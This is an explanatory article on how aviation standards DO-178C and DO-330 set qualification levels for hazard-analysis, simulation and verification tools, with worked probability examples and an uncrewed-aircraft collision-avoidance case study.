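# Qualifying hazard-analysis and safety-validation tools to the assurance level of the system they assess

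## Assurance levels, hazard models and the tools that produce safety evidence

Tool qualification is the process of gaining enough confidence in a software tool to rely on its output without checking that output separately. It matters most in industries such as aviation, where engineers must show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. These engineers use programs to calculate how likely a dangerous failure is, to simulate situations that are too rare or too risky to stage, and to check thousands of test results. A mistake in one of these programs can lead a regulator to approve an unsafe aircraft, even though the program is not part of the aircraft.

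In some cases, but not all, aviation's detailed rules require such a program to be checked as strictly as the system it assesses. The main documents are DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, and its companion DO-330, which covers software tools. RTCA, an American standards body, issued both in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued equivalent texts a month later. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts them as one way of meeting its rules, on terms set out in its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

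### From failure conditions to software levels

The safety assessment of an aircraft starts with a list of its functions, such as slowing down on the runway or showing the pilot the airspeed. Analysts ask how each function could stop or go wrong, and judge how bad the result would be. This first step is called the functional hazard assessment, and each thing that could go wrong is called a failure condition. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, describe it as mainly an expert's exercise that ends in a table. Engineers use that table to set the safety requirements and decide how much checking each function will get. If the experts do the assessment badly, the team may write the wrong requirements, and the aircraft can then be unsafe however thoroughly the team tests it.

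For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five severity classes for failure conditions and limits how often a condition in any class but the lowest may occur. DO-178C has five matching software levels, A to E.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
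| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
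| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one in a billion. The figure therefore rests on rough estimates and an assumption, and the FAA treats it as a guideline. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough on its own if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

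Probabilities of this kind suit parts that break at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, and any error it contains takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. In a simple system, engineers can hope to find every error by testing. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system could enter, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Developers rely instead on development assurance, which is planned work on requirements, design and code that gives confidence that they have found and corrected the errors.

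Developers must do more of this work when the consequences of failure are more severe. Under the FAA's 2017 circular, the safety assessment assigns each function a minimum level according to the severity of its failure conditions. DASA, the Australian defence aviation regulator, likewise bases the level on the worst credible failure condition. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but someone independent of the author must confirm 30 objectives at Level A and 18 at Level B.

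A software level expresses a judgement about how much care is proportionate to the harm a mistake could do. It is not a failure rate, so meeting the Level B objectives does not show that the software fails less than once in 10 million hours. Regulators make the same kind of judgement when they decide how much care a tool needs.

### Hazard models, simulations and other tools

A tool here is a program that engineers use to develop, analyse or check a system but that is not part of the system. One example is a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a computer. Two kinds of safety evidence depend especially on tools.

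One is the hazard model, a formal description of how failures, conditions and events combine to cause harm. In a fault tree, the analyst puts the failure condition at the top and works downwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Suppose that a catastrophe requires the main unit to fail while its backup is already broken without anyone knowing. If the chance that the backup is broken is 1 in 1,000, and the main unit fails once in a million flight hours, the probability per flight hour is

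10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹,

which just meets the target. The FAA uses these same figures as an illustration. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A shared power supply that can disable both units at once makes the true probability higher, perhaps much higher, and the sum itself gives no hint of this. For systems that move between several working and failed states, analysts may use a Markov model instead, which describes those states and the rates of failure and repair that lead from one to another.

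The other kind of evidence comes from safety-validation simulations, whose results engineers use to argue that a system is safe enough in its intended use. A team might put an automatic landing system through 100,000 simulated landings in varying winds and report how many ended outside the safe part of the runway. The result is useful only if the simulated wind and aircraft behave enough like real ones.

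The difference between verification and validation matters for both kinds of evidence. Verification checks that something meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the requirements, or a model, are right for the real use. Suppose a warning light must come on when the remaining fuel will last less than 30 minutes. An engineer verifies the system by draining the tank and confirming that the light comes on at 30 minutes, and validates the requirement by asking whether 30 minutes is long enough to reach a runway. The FAA expects developers of complex systems to do both. A fault-tree program can pass verification because its arithmetic is correct, even if the analyst's tree omits a failure that could bring down the aircraft.

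Qualification applies to a particular tool in a particular use. For example, a small program might check that every requirement has at least one test. If an engineer also reviews the whole list by hand, a fault in the program wastes some of the team's time but does little other harm. Before dropping the manual review, the team must qualify the program. The authority can then give certification credit, meaning it accepts the program's output as satisfying a required objective.

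A tool can do harm in two ways, which the rules treat very differently. It can put an error into the product. For example, a code generator, which turns a design diagram into a working program, might write "less than" where the diagram has "less than or equal to", putting a fault in the aircraft. A tool can also fail to reveal an existing error, as when a program that searches code for divisions by zero misses one. This second kind of failure does no damage unless a developer has also made a mistake, and another check may still catch that mistake. That is a good reason to ask less of checking tools, though a weaker one where the team has dropped its other checks because it has the tool.

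DO-178B divided tools into two classes, "development tools" and "verification tools". Its successor, DO-178C, replaces these classes with three criteria, which together with the software level determine which of five tool qualification levels applies to a tool.

### Why autonomy increases the reliance on tools

On a conventional aircraft, the crew is part of the safety case. When analysts judge the severity of a failure, the FAA allows them to count the crew's ability to recognise it and limit its effects, provided that the crew can notice it in time and that this is not used as a substitute for sound design. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is reasonable. A pilot can also respond to situations that no analyst foresaw, a benefit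 that the fault tree does not include.

As autonomy increases, this work passes to the machine. Mbaye and colleagues give the example of severe weather. If the operator of a conventional aircraft fails to deal with it, that counts as human error and is a matter of pilot qualification, but on an autonomous aircraft dealing with it can become a matter of design. Analysts then have more hazards to consider, including some that arise when nothing has broken, from disturbances or from interactions between the aircraft, its surroundings and other systems. Severity is also harder to judge, since losing an uncrewed aircraft over a city may be far worse than losing it over open country. Much of the information about how the aircraft will operate may not exist at the time of the first assessment.

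Physical testing cannot cover all this. Even a simple description of an encounter between two aircraft needs eight numbers: three for relative position, two for the speeds, two for the rates of climb and one for the angle between the courses. If each number can take ten values, there are 100 million encounters, and flying one every ten minutes without a break would take about 1,900 years. Approving a system by counting accidents in service is no more practical. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 11 years to log 10 million hours, and any significant change to the software would cast doubt on the hours already flown. Developers therefore turn to simulation and calculation.

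*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who had built autonomous systems or used model-based methods, in which engineers develop software from a formal model of the design. For checking autonomous components during development, the most frequent answer was simulation-based testing (20%), followed by unit and integration testing, which runs pieces of the software alone and then together (19%), and manual review of models or code (18%). Automated model analysis, in which a program examines the design model itself, accounted for only 3% of answers. For checking the models, the most frequent answer was testing (30%), followed by simulation (24%), manual review (20%) and automated analysis (10%).

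The paper presents these figures as percentages of respondents, but only 34 people answered the question about autonomous components, and no whole number out of 34 comes to 19%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figures are probably shares of all choices made. If so, more than 20% of the developers used simulation. The answers date from April to June 2019, six years before publication, when only 12% of the components in the survey used machine learning. Space projects were much better represented than aviation, and the team recruited partly through its own contacts. The order of the top three methods means little in so small a sample, but the gap between them and automated analysis is wide enough to take more seriously, at least for 2019. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are now repeating the survey.

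Only 24% of the systems in the survey had gone through certification, so most of these teams had probably never faced the formal question of qualifying a tool. Mbaye and colleagues found that most existing hazard-analysis software helps the user enter and organise data, while the analyst still has to think of the hazards. They would like computers to do more of the analysis, using simulation and records of past incidents to help find dangerous scenarios. If that happens, analysts will depend more on the tools being right.

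### An uncrewed aircraft and four tools

An uncrewed cargo aircraft that shares airspace with other traffic might have a collision-avoidance function that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, makes the aircraft climb, descend or turn without waiting for a remote pilot. Real systems for uncrewed aircraft have similar parts. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020) covers one module for surveillance and tracking and another for resolving threats.

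The safety assessment of this imaginary aircraft has classed the worst credible failure of the function as hazardous, which makes its software Level B. Another team might argue that a wrong turn could cause a mid-air collision, call the failure catastrophic and arrive at Level A. The probability limits for large aeroplanes would not automatically apply to such an aircraft either, but the step from severity to software level works in the same way. Four tools support the project:

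- A fault-tree program. Analysts enter the ways in which sensors, computers and power supplies can fail, with a rate for each. The program finds the combinations that would disable the function or make it give a wrong command, and calculates their total probability.
- An encounter simulator. It generates a large number of meetings between aircraft and runs each one twice, with the avoidance function and without it. If 1,000 of the runs without the function end in a near collision, and 80 of the runs with it do, the team reports that the function removes 92% of the risk.
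- An automatic checker of test results. The team runs the avoidance software on thousands of prepared inputs, and the checker compares each output with the expected one and marks it as a pass or a fail. Engineers look into the fails. Nobody reads the passes.
- An optimiser. On computers on the ground, it works through the possible combinations of distance, speed and climb rate and calculates the best manoeuvre for each, counting a collision as very costly and an unnecessary turn as slightly costly. The result is a large table. In flight, the avoidance software looks up the entry closest to the current situation and carries out the manoeuvre it finds there.

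The optimiser runs on the ground and produces a table that the aircraft carries on board. The simulator then tests the avoidance function with the same table. For both programs, the team uses a single source to describe how other aircraft move.

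## How an error in a tool can make an unsafe system look safe

When the collision-avoidance software passes its simulated encounters, the team has reason to trust it more than before. How much more depends on how well the simulator separates safe designs from unsafe ones. Let p be the chance, before any testing, that the design is unsafe. Let β be the chance that the tool misses the fault and passes an unsafe design, and let α be the chance of a false alarm, in which the tool fails a safe design. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a design is unsafe although the tool passed it:

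P(unsafe | passed) = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)(1 − α))

The fraction is the share of all designs that are unsafe but pass, divided by the share of all designs that pass.

Suppose that 1% of designs are unsafe (p = 0.01), and that the tool rejects 5% of safe designs (α = 0.05) and passes 10% of unsafe ones (β = 0.1). Of 10,000 designs, 100 are unsafe, and the tool passes 10 of them. It also passes 9,405 of the 9,900 safe designs. So 10 of the 9,415 designs that pass are unsafe, or about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 before the test. If the tool's developers can reduce β to 0.001, the chance that a passing design is unsafe falls to about 1 in 94,000.

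False alarms have little effect on these results. Without them, the chance that a passed design is unsafe would fall only from 1 in 940 to 1 in 991. False alarms take up engineers' time but do not let unsafe designs through. The miss rate matters far more, and the team cannot tell what it is from a pass. A tool with a miss rate (β) of 0.95 would pass safe and unsafe designs equally often, so the chance that a passed design is unsafe would stay at 1 in 100.

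The miss rate is also an average over many possible faults. A fault-tree program that mishandles one kind of shared power supply will mishandle it every time, so running it again gives no protection. Repeated runs help more with a simulator that generates encounters at random, but only for encounters it can generate.

### Very small calculated risks

A hazard model produces a number instead of a pass or a fail, and the number is often tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined how far anyone should believe such numbers. Their main example was the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any very small calculated probability. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the analysis is sound. To get the probability of the catastrophe itself, one must also allow for the chance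 that the analysis is wrong. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the analysis is sound, and ¬A means that it is not, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Suppose that a fault-tree program puts the rate of a catastrophic failure at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, exactly the limit for a large aeroplane. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program has a flaw affecting this result, and that the true rate in that case is 10⁻⁵. The sum is

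10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

which is about 11 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the program had reported 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, the total would still be about 10⁻⁸. For the flaw to add no more than the claimed rate itself, its probability would have to be 1 in 10,000 or less.

The total is an average over two possibilities, and no actual fleet would have that rate. Over ten million flight hours, the expected number of accidents is 0.01 for a fleet with the claimed rate and 100 for a fleet with the higher rate. In practice, the regulator would ground the second fleet after the first few accidents, so the average overstates the eventual number of crashes but not the danger to the first passengers.

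Ord and colleagues also use a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in their example, and support it with work by Cokol and colleagues on biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite having strong reasons to be careful. None of this evidence concerns engineering software. The chance of a flaw may be much lower in a fault-tree program that hundreds of companies have used for decades, or much higher in a simulator that two people wrote for one project.

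The rate if there is a flaw, 10⁻⁵ in the example, is even harder to estimate. Many flaws change nothing important. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived similar collisions in nature, but nobody would be around to notice if it had not. After they repaired the argument, the estimated risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the original conclusion still held.

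When the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the analysis pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. If the calculated risk were 50%, the true risk could just as easily be lower than higher if the analysis were flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses very low estimates as a problem for courts, gives the example of the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be sure enough of the reasoning behind a number to justify a probability that low.

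Ord and colleagues limit their argument to very high stakes, and say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire would not justify the additional analysis. The stakes of an airliner crash fall between those of a house fire and a global catastrophe. The argument still applies to aviation because its limits are so low that an error adding only 10⁻⁸ per hour is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

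### Mistakes at the start of the safety assessment

An error in an ordinary test tool usually spoils one piece of evidence, but an error in a hazard-analysis tool can do wider damage because the safety assessment comes first and its results determine the software level. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that a function can fail by stopping, by working incorrectly or by acting when it should not, and that stopping is often the least serious. If the collision-avoidance function stops, the cargo aircraft is no worse off than one without it, but a sudden uncommanded climb could put the aircraft in the path of another.

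Suppose that analysts use a program to list the failure conditions, and it covers loss of function but omits unintended action. They might then rate the worst failure as major instead of hazardous and assign Level C instead of Level B. The total number of objectives would fall only from 69 to 62, but the number that need checking by an independent person would fall by 13, according to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015). If the analysts assigned Level D, only 26 objectives would remain, and the developers could go from high-level requirements to code without the more detailed requirements in between.

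Less careful development raises p, and less careful checking raises β. The requirements for the project's other tools may also be weaker, because they depend partly on the software level. If the mistake doubles both p and β in the earlier example, to 0.02 and 0.2, the chance that a design is unsafe after passing rises from 1 in 940 to about 1 in 230.

More checking later might not help. If nobody has listed the unwanted climb as a hazard, there may be no requirement to prevent it and no test for it. Every tool can then work correctly and every test can pass. Rushby noted in 2015, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that investigators had traced some serious aeroplane incidents to the software's requirements, but none to software that failed to meet its requirements. That record suggests that the early steps deserve at least as much care as the later ones. But it may partly reflect how strictly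 developers already check the code, so it does not show that hazard-analysis tools are less reliable than test tools.

### When the system and the tool share an error

Engineers can estimate β by planting known faults in a design and counting how many the tool finds. The estimate will be too low if the real faults tend to be ones the tool cannot detect. This happens when the system and the tool depend on the same wrong assumption.

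In the cargo aircraft project, the optimiser and the encounter simulator take their description of other aircraft from the same source. Suppose this source gives 3,000 feet per minute as the maximum climb rate of any aircraft. The optimiser will then calculate manoeuvres that may not work against a fast-climbing military jet, and the simulator will never generate such a jet. For this fault β is 1, however many encounters the team runs. Both programs may be free of programming errors, so even the strictest code verification would not reveal the problem.

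Rushby gives illustrative figures for a similar case. Developers derive both the system and the test oracle from one specification. (The oracle supplies the expected answers with which a checker compares the system's outputs.) The specification has a 99% chance of being right. The other probabilities depend on it:

| | If the specification is right | If the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System is correct | 99% | 50% |
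| Oracle is correct | 95% | 2% |

An incorrect system passes its tests 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% of the time if it is not. With these figures, about 0.21% of projects end with an incorrect system that has passed its tests. A wrong specification occurs in only 1% of projects but accounts for about 70% of these failures. An analyst who treated errors in the system and the oracle as independent would calculate less than half the correct figure. The inputs are invented, so the exact results mean little, but with any similar inputs, a rare error shared by the system and the oracle would still cause most of these failures.

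A small experiment shows how a simulator and a vehicle's design can agree with each other and both be wrong about the equipment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a golf cart whose speed control used machine learning to recognise people and vehicles. They ran it in a fully virtual simulator and also in a laboratory, where the cart drove on rollers in front of printed panels. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory:

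- The cart often failed to recognise the vehicle ahead.
- After a single braking command, it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
- Its laser sensor missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot, which the sensor was there to cover.

Bloomfield and colleagues attributed these problems to wrong assumptions about how the surroundings and the bought-in equipment would behave, rather than to the control algorithm, which the virtual tests had concentrated on. Some of this is not a fair criticism of the simulator. The recognition software often mistook the printed car for a bed, probably because of the white space around it, which would not be there on a road. The braking problem is better evidence, since one false reading could stop the cart anywhere.

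The simulator processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so the delay grew as the test went on. Its timing also varied between runs, so the same test could unfold differently each time. If a result changed after the engineers modified the software, they could not assume that the modification was the cause.

### Should the tool meet the same standard as the system?

The argument for equal assurance is that if a simulator's result is the team's main reason for believing that an aircraft is safe, the team can hardly be more confident in the aircraft than in the simulator. Careful work elsewhere does not make up for one weakly supported claim. Rushby gives the example of a safety claim that depends on ten independent supporting claims all being true. If the evidence makes each of them 99% probable, the probability that all ten hold is about 90%. Lowering one of the ten to 50% reduces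 that probability to 46%, whereas lowering all ten to 95% reduces it to 60%. On this reasoning, a team that develops its software to a high standard but accepts a tool with little scrutiny has divided its effort badly. Rushby considers the method crude and too pessimistic, and points out that some claims matter more than others.

Other evidence, however, may catch a fault that a checking tool misses. If a second tool has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, the two together miss only 1% of unsafe designs. The chance that a design is unsafe then falls from 1 in 940 after passing one tool to about 1 in 9,000 after passing both. Two ordinary tools may also cost much less than one exceptional tool. Similarly, Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first.

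Standish (2020), in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, offers some practical support from British defence projects. The thesis concludes that varied, independent evidence can reach the same level of compliance as a full process-based approach, in which developers follow a set life cycle and assessors check it against fixed objectives. However, it covers safety-critical software rather than tools. It also relies on assessors' ratings of the evidence, so "the same level" means that assessors found the evidence equally convincing, not that the software failed equally rarely.

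Engineers can often check a tool's output without knowing much about its code. They can review the combinations of failures that a fault-tree program lists, or run the same tree through a second program. If they check every result that matters, an error in the tool can make an unsafe system look safe only if the check misses it. Checks are less help when the tool omits something, because a person reading a list of 40 combinations may not notice that a forty-first is missing.

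Cost may be the most persuasive objection. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 brought the chance of an unsafe design down to 1 in 94,000. Leaving β at 0.1 and reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 brings it to 1 in 95,000, almost the same. A team with a fixed budget should therefore spend it where it removes the most risk per dollar, which will often be on the aircraft. Work on the aircraft has the added advantage that no tool can miss a fault the designers never introduce. A strict rule could even reduce checking if developers gave up useful simulators because their suppliers had never worked to an aviation standard.

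Strict verification of a program also covers only part of what can go wrong. Ord and colleagues divide an analysis into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which must be good enough for the result to hold. In a fault tree, the theory includes the rule that one may multiply the probabilities of independent failures. The model is the particular tree that the analyst drew, and the program does the calculations. If the theory is sound, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate and the calculations have a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that something is wrong is

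1 − 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 1.1%

Making calculation errors a hundred times rarer reduces this only to about 1.0%. The money would be better spent checking whether the tree is complete.

Even software that people have used for years can contain calculation errors. An error in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because the routine failed only on very large lists. But some of the worst surprises come from errors in the model rather than in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

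These objections weaken the argument for equal assurance but do not refute it, because they all depend on something besides the tool: another tool with different weaknesses, a person who checks the output, or a design team good enough to make faults rare.

### Why the formulas do not set a level

None of the values of p, α and β above comes from a standard. DO-178C assigns no miss rate to a tool qualification level, just as it assigns no failure rate to a software level, so an engineer cannot put "Level B" into either formula. An engineer can use the formulas to find which uncertainty matters most and roughly how much confidence in a tool a claim requires, but not to determine which set of objectives would provide that confidence.

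Rushby suggests connecting assurance levels to the probability of failure by treating assurance work as grounds for believing that the software has no faults at all. Software without faults never fails to meet its requirements, however long it runs. So if engineers are justified in being 99% sure that the software has no faults, there is at least a 99% chance that a whole fleet will fly for its entire life without a software failure of this kind. The same reasoning could apply to a tool. A higher assurance level would then justify more confidence that the tool has no faults, but Rushby gives no table for converting levels into probabilities and accepts that the starting probabilities are hard to obtain. Rushby sees such calculations as useful mainly for exploring how different kinds of evidence contribute. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by assigning tool levels by rule.

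### What guidance for autonomous systems asks of tools

Several of the engineers who tested the golf cart later wrote templates for safety arguments for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). They expect developers to use simulation in hazard analysis, partly because it may reveal hazards that nobody had thought of. They say developers should then show that the simulator's software and hardware are fit for purpose and that its settings suit the system being analysed. They acknowledge that this may be difficult with off-the-shelf tools not intended for safety-critical work.

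The templates also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim in a safety argument might not hold. One is that the simulation tools are unreliable because they represent reality poorly or have faults in their code. The suggested remedies are to review the outputs, compare the tool with benchmarks, improve it, or study how it is likely to fail. If simulated trials are not realistic enough, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using several simulations with different degrees of realism. They ask for evidence in proportion to the risk but do not say how much is enough, so two teams could follow the same template and do very different amounts of work.

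The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, says in its objectives for autonomous systems (SCSC-153B) that test results can support a safety argument only if there is confidence in the test environment, which includes the equipment, code and test cases. It adds that developers should protect that environment from uncontrolled changes and validate any part that represents the real world. The University of York's *Using simulation* likewise says that a simulation should represent the real world well enough for its use.

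The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that a system that learns by trial and error in a simulation may learn to exploit a defect that does not exist in reality. A test in the same simulation shares the defect, so it would not reveal the problem. The club suggests training the system in one simulated environment and evaluating it in another, but warns that this is likely to be expensive and that the results may be hard to compare. For machine-learning libraries, which developers seldom write to safety standards, it suggests comparing the results of libraries written independently by different teams.

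The club comes closest to the aviation rules when it discusses software that prepares training data. An error in that software can carry over into the finished system's behaviour, so the club compares it to a tool that can introduce errors, rather than one that can only fail to detect them, and considers tool qualification levels relevant to it. The objectives are still fairly new, and the 2022 edition describes them as based more on theory than on practice and not yet "proven through use". SASWG's later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), keeps the same aim and scope.

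## How DO-178C decides which tools must be qualified, and to what level

Under the guidance for autonomous systems, developers should justify their trust in a tool, but the guidance doesn't specify how much justification is enough. DO-178C is more specific. Under section 12.2, developers first determine whether a tool needs qualification. If it does, they decide which of three criteria fits how they use it, then look up a tool qualification level (TQL) in a table. The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, and DO-330 specifies the evidence needed for each.

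The developers propose the level, with their reasons, in a plan they submit to the aviation authority. The FAA's guide for its engineers, *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), says they should confirm that the proposed level is right for how the tool is used and for the software's level.

### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification if the team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output. A program that draws charts for progress meetings replaces no required process, so it doesn't need qualification. Teams do not normally qualify a compiler, even though it produces code that runs on the aircraft, because they test the compiled program.

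To verify a tool's output, the team has to meet every DO-178C objective that applies to that kind of output, as the aviation-software consultant Frédéric Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* (2015). A quick look is not enough. For source code, the team must check that the code meets the detailed requirements, follows the planned structure and the coding rules, and runs within its time and memory limits. A program that compares the code with the design could confirm that the two match, but it could not show the code's worst-case running time, so the team would have to establish that another way.

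A team that verifies the output also gets less credit than one that qualifies the tool. For example, a team that generates source code from a design model with an unqualified generator must do all the tests of the code against the detailed requirements. If it has qualified the generator, it may be able to skip some of them, because it has already done equivalent tests on the generator.

### The three criteria and the table of levels

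If the tool needs qualification, one of these criteria applies:

- **Criterion 1.** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2.** The tool automates verification, so it could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing something else. This may be a different verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
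- **Criterion 3.** The tool, within its intended use, could fail to detect an error, and Criterion 2 does not apply.

The criterion and the software level together give the tool's level:

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tool could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 (the tool could miss an error, and the team reduces other work because of it) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
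| 3 (the tool could miss an error, but the team reduces nothing else) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Level E does not appear because it has no objectives, so a tool has nothing to earn credit for.

The tool's level changes with each software level only under Criterion 1. Under Criterion 2 it changes once, between Levels B and C, and under Criterion 3 it is the same for all software levels. A team that uses an analysis tool to drop tests on Level A software, where a failure could destroy an aeroplane, needs to qualify the tool only to TQL-4. A code generator needs the same level for Level D software, where a failure would give the crew slightly more work.

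### Why checking tools face lower demands

Many faults in a code generator never reach the aircraft. If the generator crashes, there is no code to install, and if it writes code that breaks the rules of the programming language, the compiler rejects it. A wrong comment doesn't affect how the code runs. Pothon concludes that a fault in a code generator affects safety only if the code departs from the design and no later step catches the difference.

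The harm a checking tool can do depends on how often developers make the mistakes it is meant to catch. Suppose 1 in 20 software modules contains a certain kind of mistake, and a checker misses 1 in 100 of these mistakes. After checking, 1 in 2,000 modules still contains one. A code generator that put such a mistake into 1 in 100 modules would do 20 times as much damage, before any other check. The difference is this large only because developers seldom make the mistake. If half of the modules contained it, the generator would do only twice as much damage as the checker.

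Strict demands on checking tools could also drive teams back to checking by hand. Pothon (2013) reports in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the committee behind the rules wanted to encourage automation, because programs can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. Its condition was that a tool should be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. This modest standard makes sense as long as the tool replaces only that work.

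### Why DO-178C added Criterion 2

DO-178B, published in 1992, had no such condition. It required development tools, which could insert an error, to meet the same objectives as the airborne software. For verification tools, which could only miss an error, the team only had to show that the tool met its operational requirements (the user's statement of what the tool must do) under normal conditions.

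Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, describes two problems with this scheme. The names could mislead readers about what a tool did, and some objectives for airborne software made little sense for a program on a desktop computer. Software that runs out of memory in flight could disable a function the aircraft needs, whereas a desktop tool that runs out may only need to be restarted.

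According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE worked on DO-178C from March 2005 to November 2011. The committee moved DO-178B's development tools to Criterion 1 and divided its verification tools between Criteria 2 and 3. It generally aimed not to make the rules harder to satisfy, and TQL-5 requires about as much as DO-178B required of a verification tool. The exception is Criterion 2 at Levels A and B, which requires the stricter TQL-4.

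The exception exists because DO-178C relies on several checks, so that one may catch what another misses. A team that drops one check because of a tool's results on another has fewer chances to find an error. For example, a program that searches Level B source code for possible divisions by zero falls under Criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 if it only replaces the engineers' own search. If the team also uses its results to justify skipping the tests that feed zeros into the running software, the same program falls under Criterion 2 and needs TQL-4.

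If the program missed 5% of such errors and the tests independently missed 30%, together they would miss 1.5%. Without the tests, the program alone would miss 5%, more than three times as many. This calculation is not in DO-178C, but it shows why the same tool may deserve more scrutiny when the team relies on it more. Criterion 2 would also apply if the team left out code to guard against division by zero because the program had found no danger of it.

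The boundary between Criteria 2 and 3 depends on what counts as a different process. A team could describe its tool as automating "the verification that no division by zero can occur" and argue that the tests it drops were part of the same process. Pothon offers a more practical rule: Criterion 3 applies if the team claims credit only for objectives that concern the item the tool examines, such as the source code. Tests of the running program serve other objectives, so Criterion 2 applies if the team drops them.

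The difference between TQL-5 and TQL-4 can matter a great deal for a bought-in tool, because TQL-4 requires evidence about how its maker developed it, and the maker may not have that evidence or may not want to share it. In that case, the team has several options:

- It can keep the tests and qualify the tool to TQL-5.
- It can produce the missing evidence itself, which DO-330 allows for commercial tools.
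- It can start with TQL-5, keep the tests for the time being, and record what they find. If they never find anything that the tool missed, the team can use this record to support a later application for TQL-4.

A clean record may be weaker evidence than it appears. If the developers made 20 relevant mistakes over several projects, a tool that misses 5% of such mistakes would still have a 36% chance of catching all 20. A team would need a much longer record, or would have to plant errors, to rule out a 5% miss rate.

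As another solution, Pothon suggests running two tools that work in different ways and qualifying each to TQL-5, instead of qualifying one to TQL-4. This fits the argument that independent checks are worth more together, but it is Pothon's own view. Members of the Forum for Aeronautical Software, an industry discussion group, could not agree on this, so a team should ask its authority before relying on it.

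### Tools that teams qualified under DO-178B

Many companies still use tools that they qualified under the old rules. The FAA covers these tools in its 2017 circular on airborne software, AC 20-115D, which it still listed as active in March 2026. The European regulator's counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), matches old classes to new levels in the same way. The last column below applies when a company wants to declare that modified DO-178B software now satisfies DO-178C.

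| DO-178B class | DO-178C criterion | Software level | Level now required | Can the company keep its old qualification process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development tool | 1 | A, B, C, D | TQL-1, 2, 3, 4 respectively | Yes, if the tool's old level was high enough |
| Verification tool | 2 | A, B | TQL-4 | No, it should requalify the tool under DO-330 |
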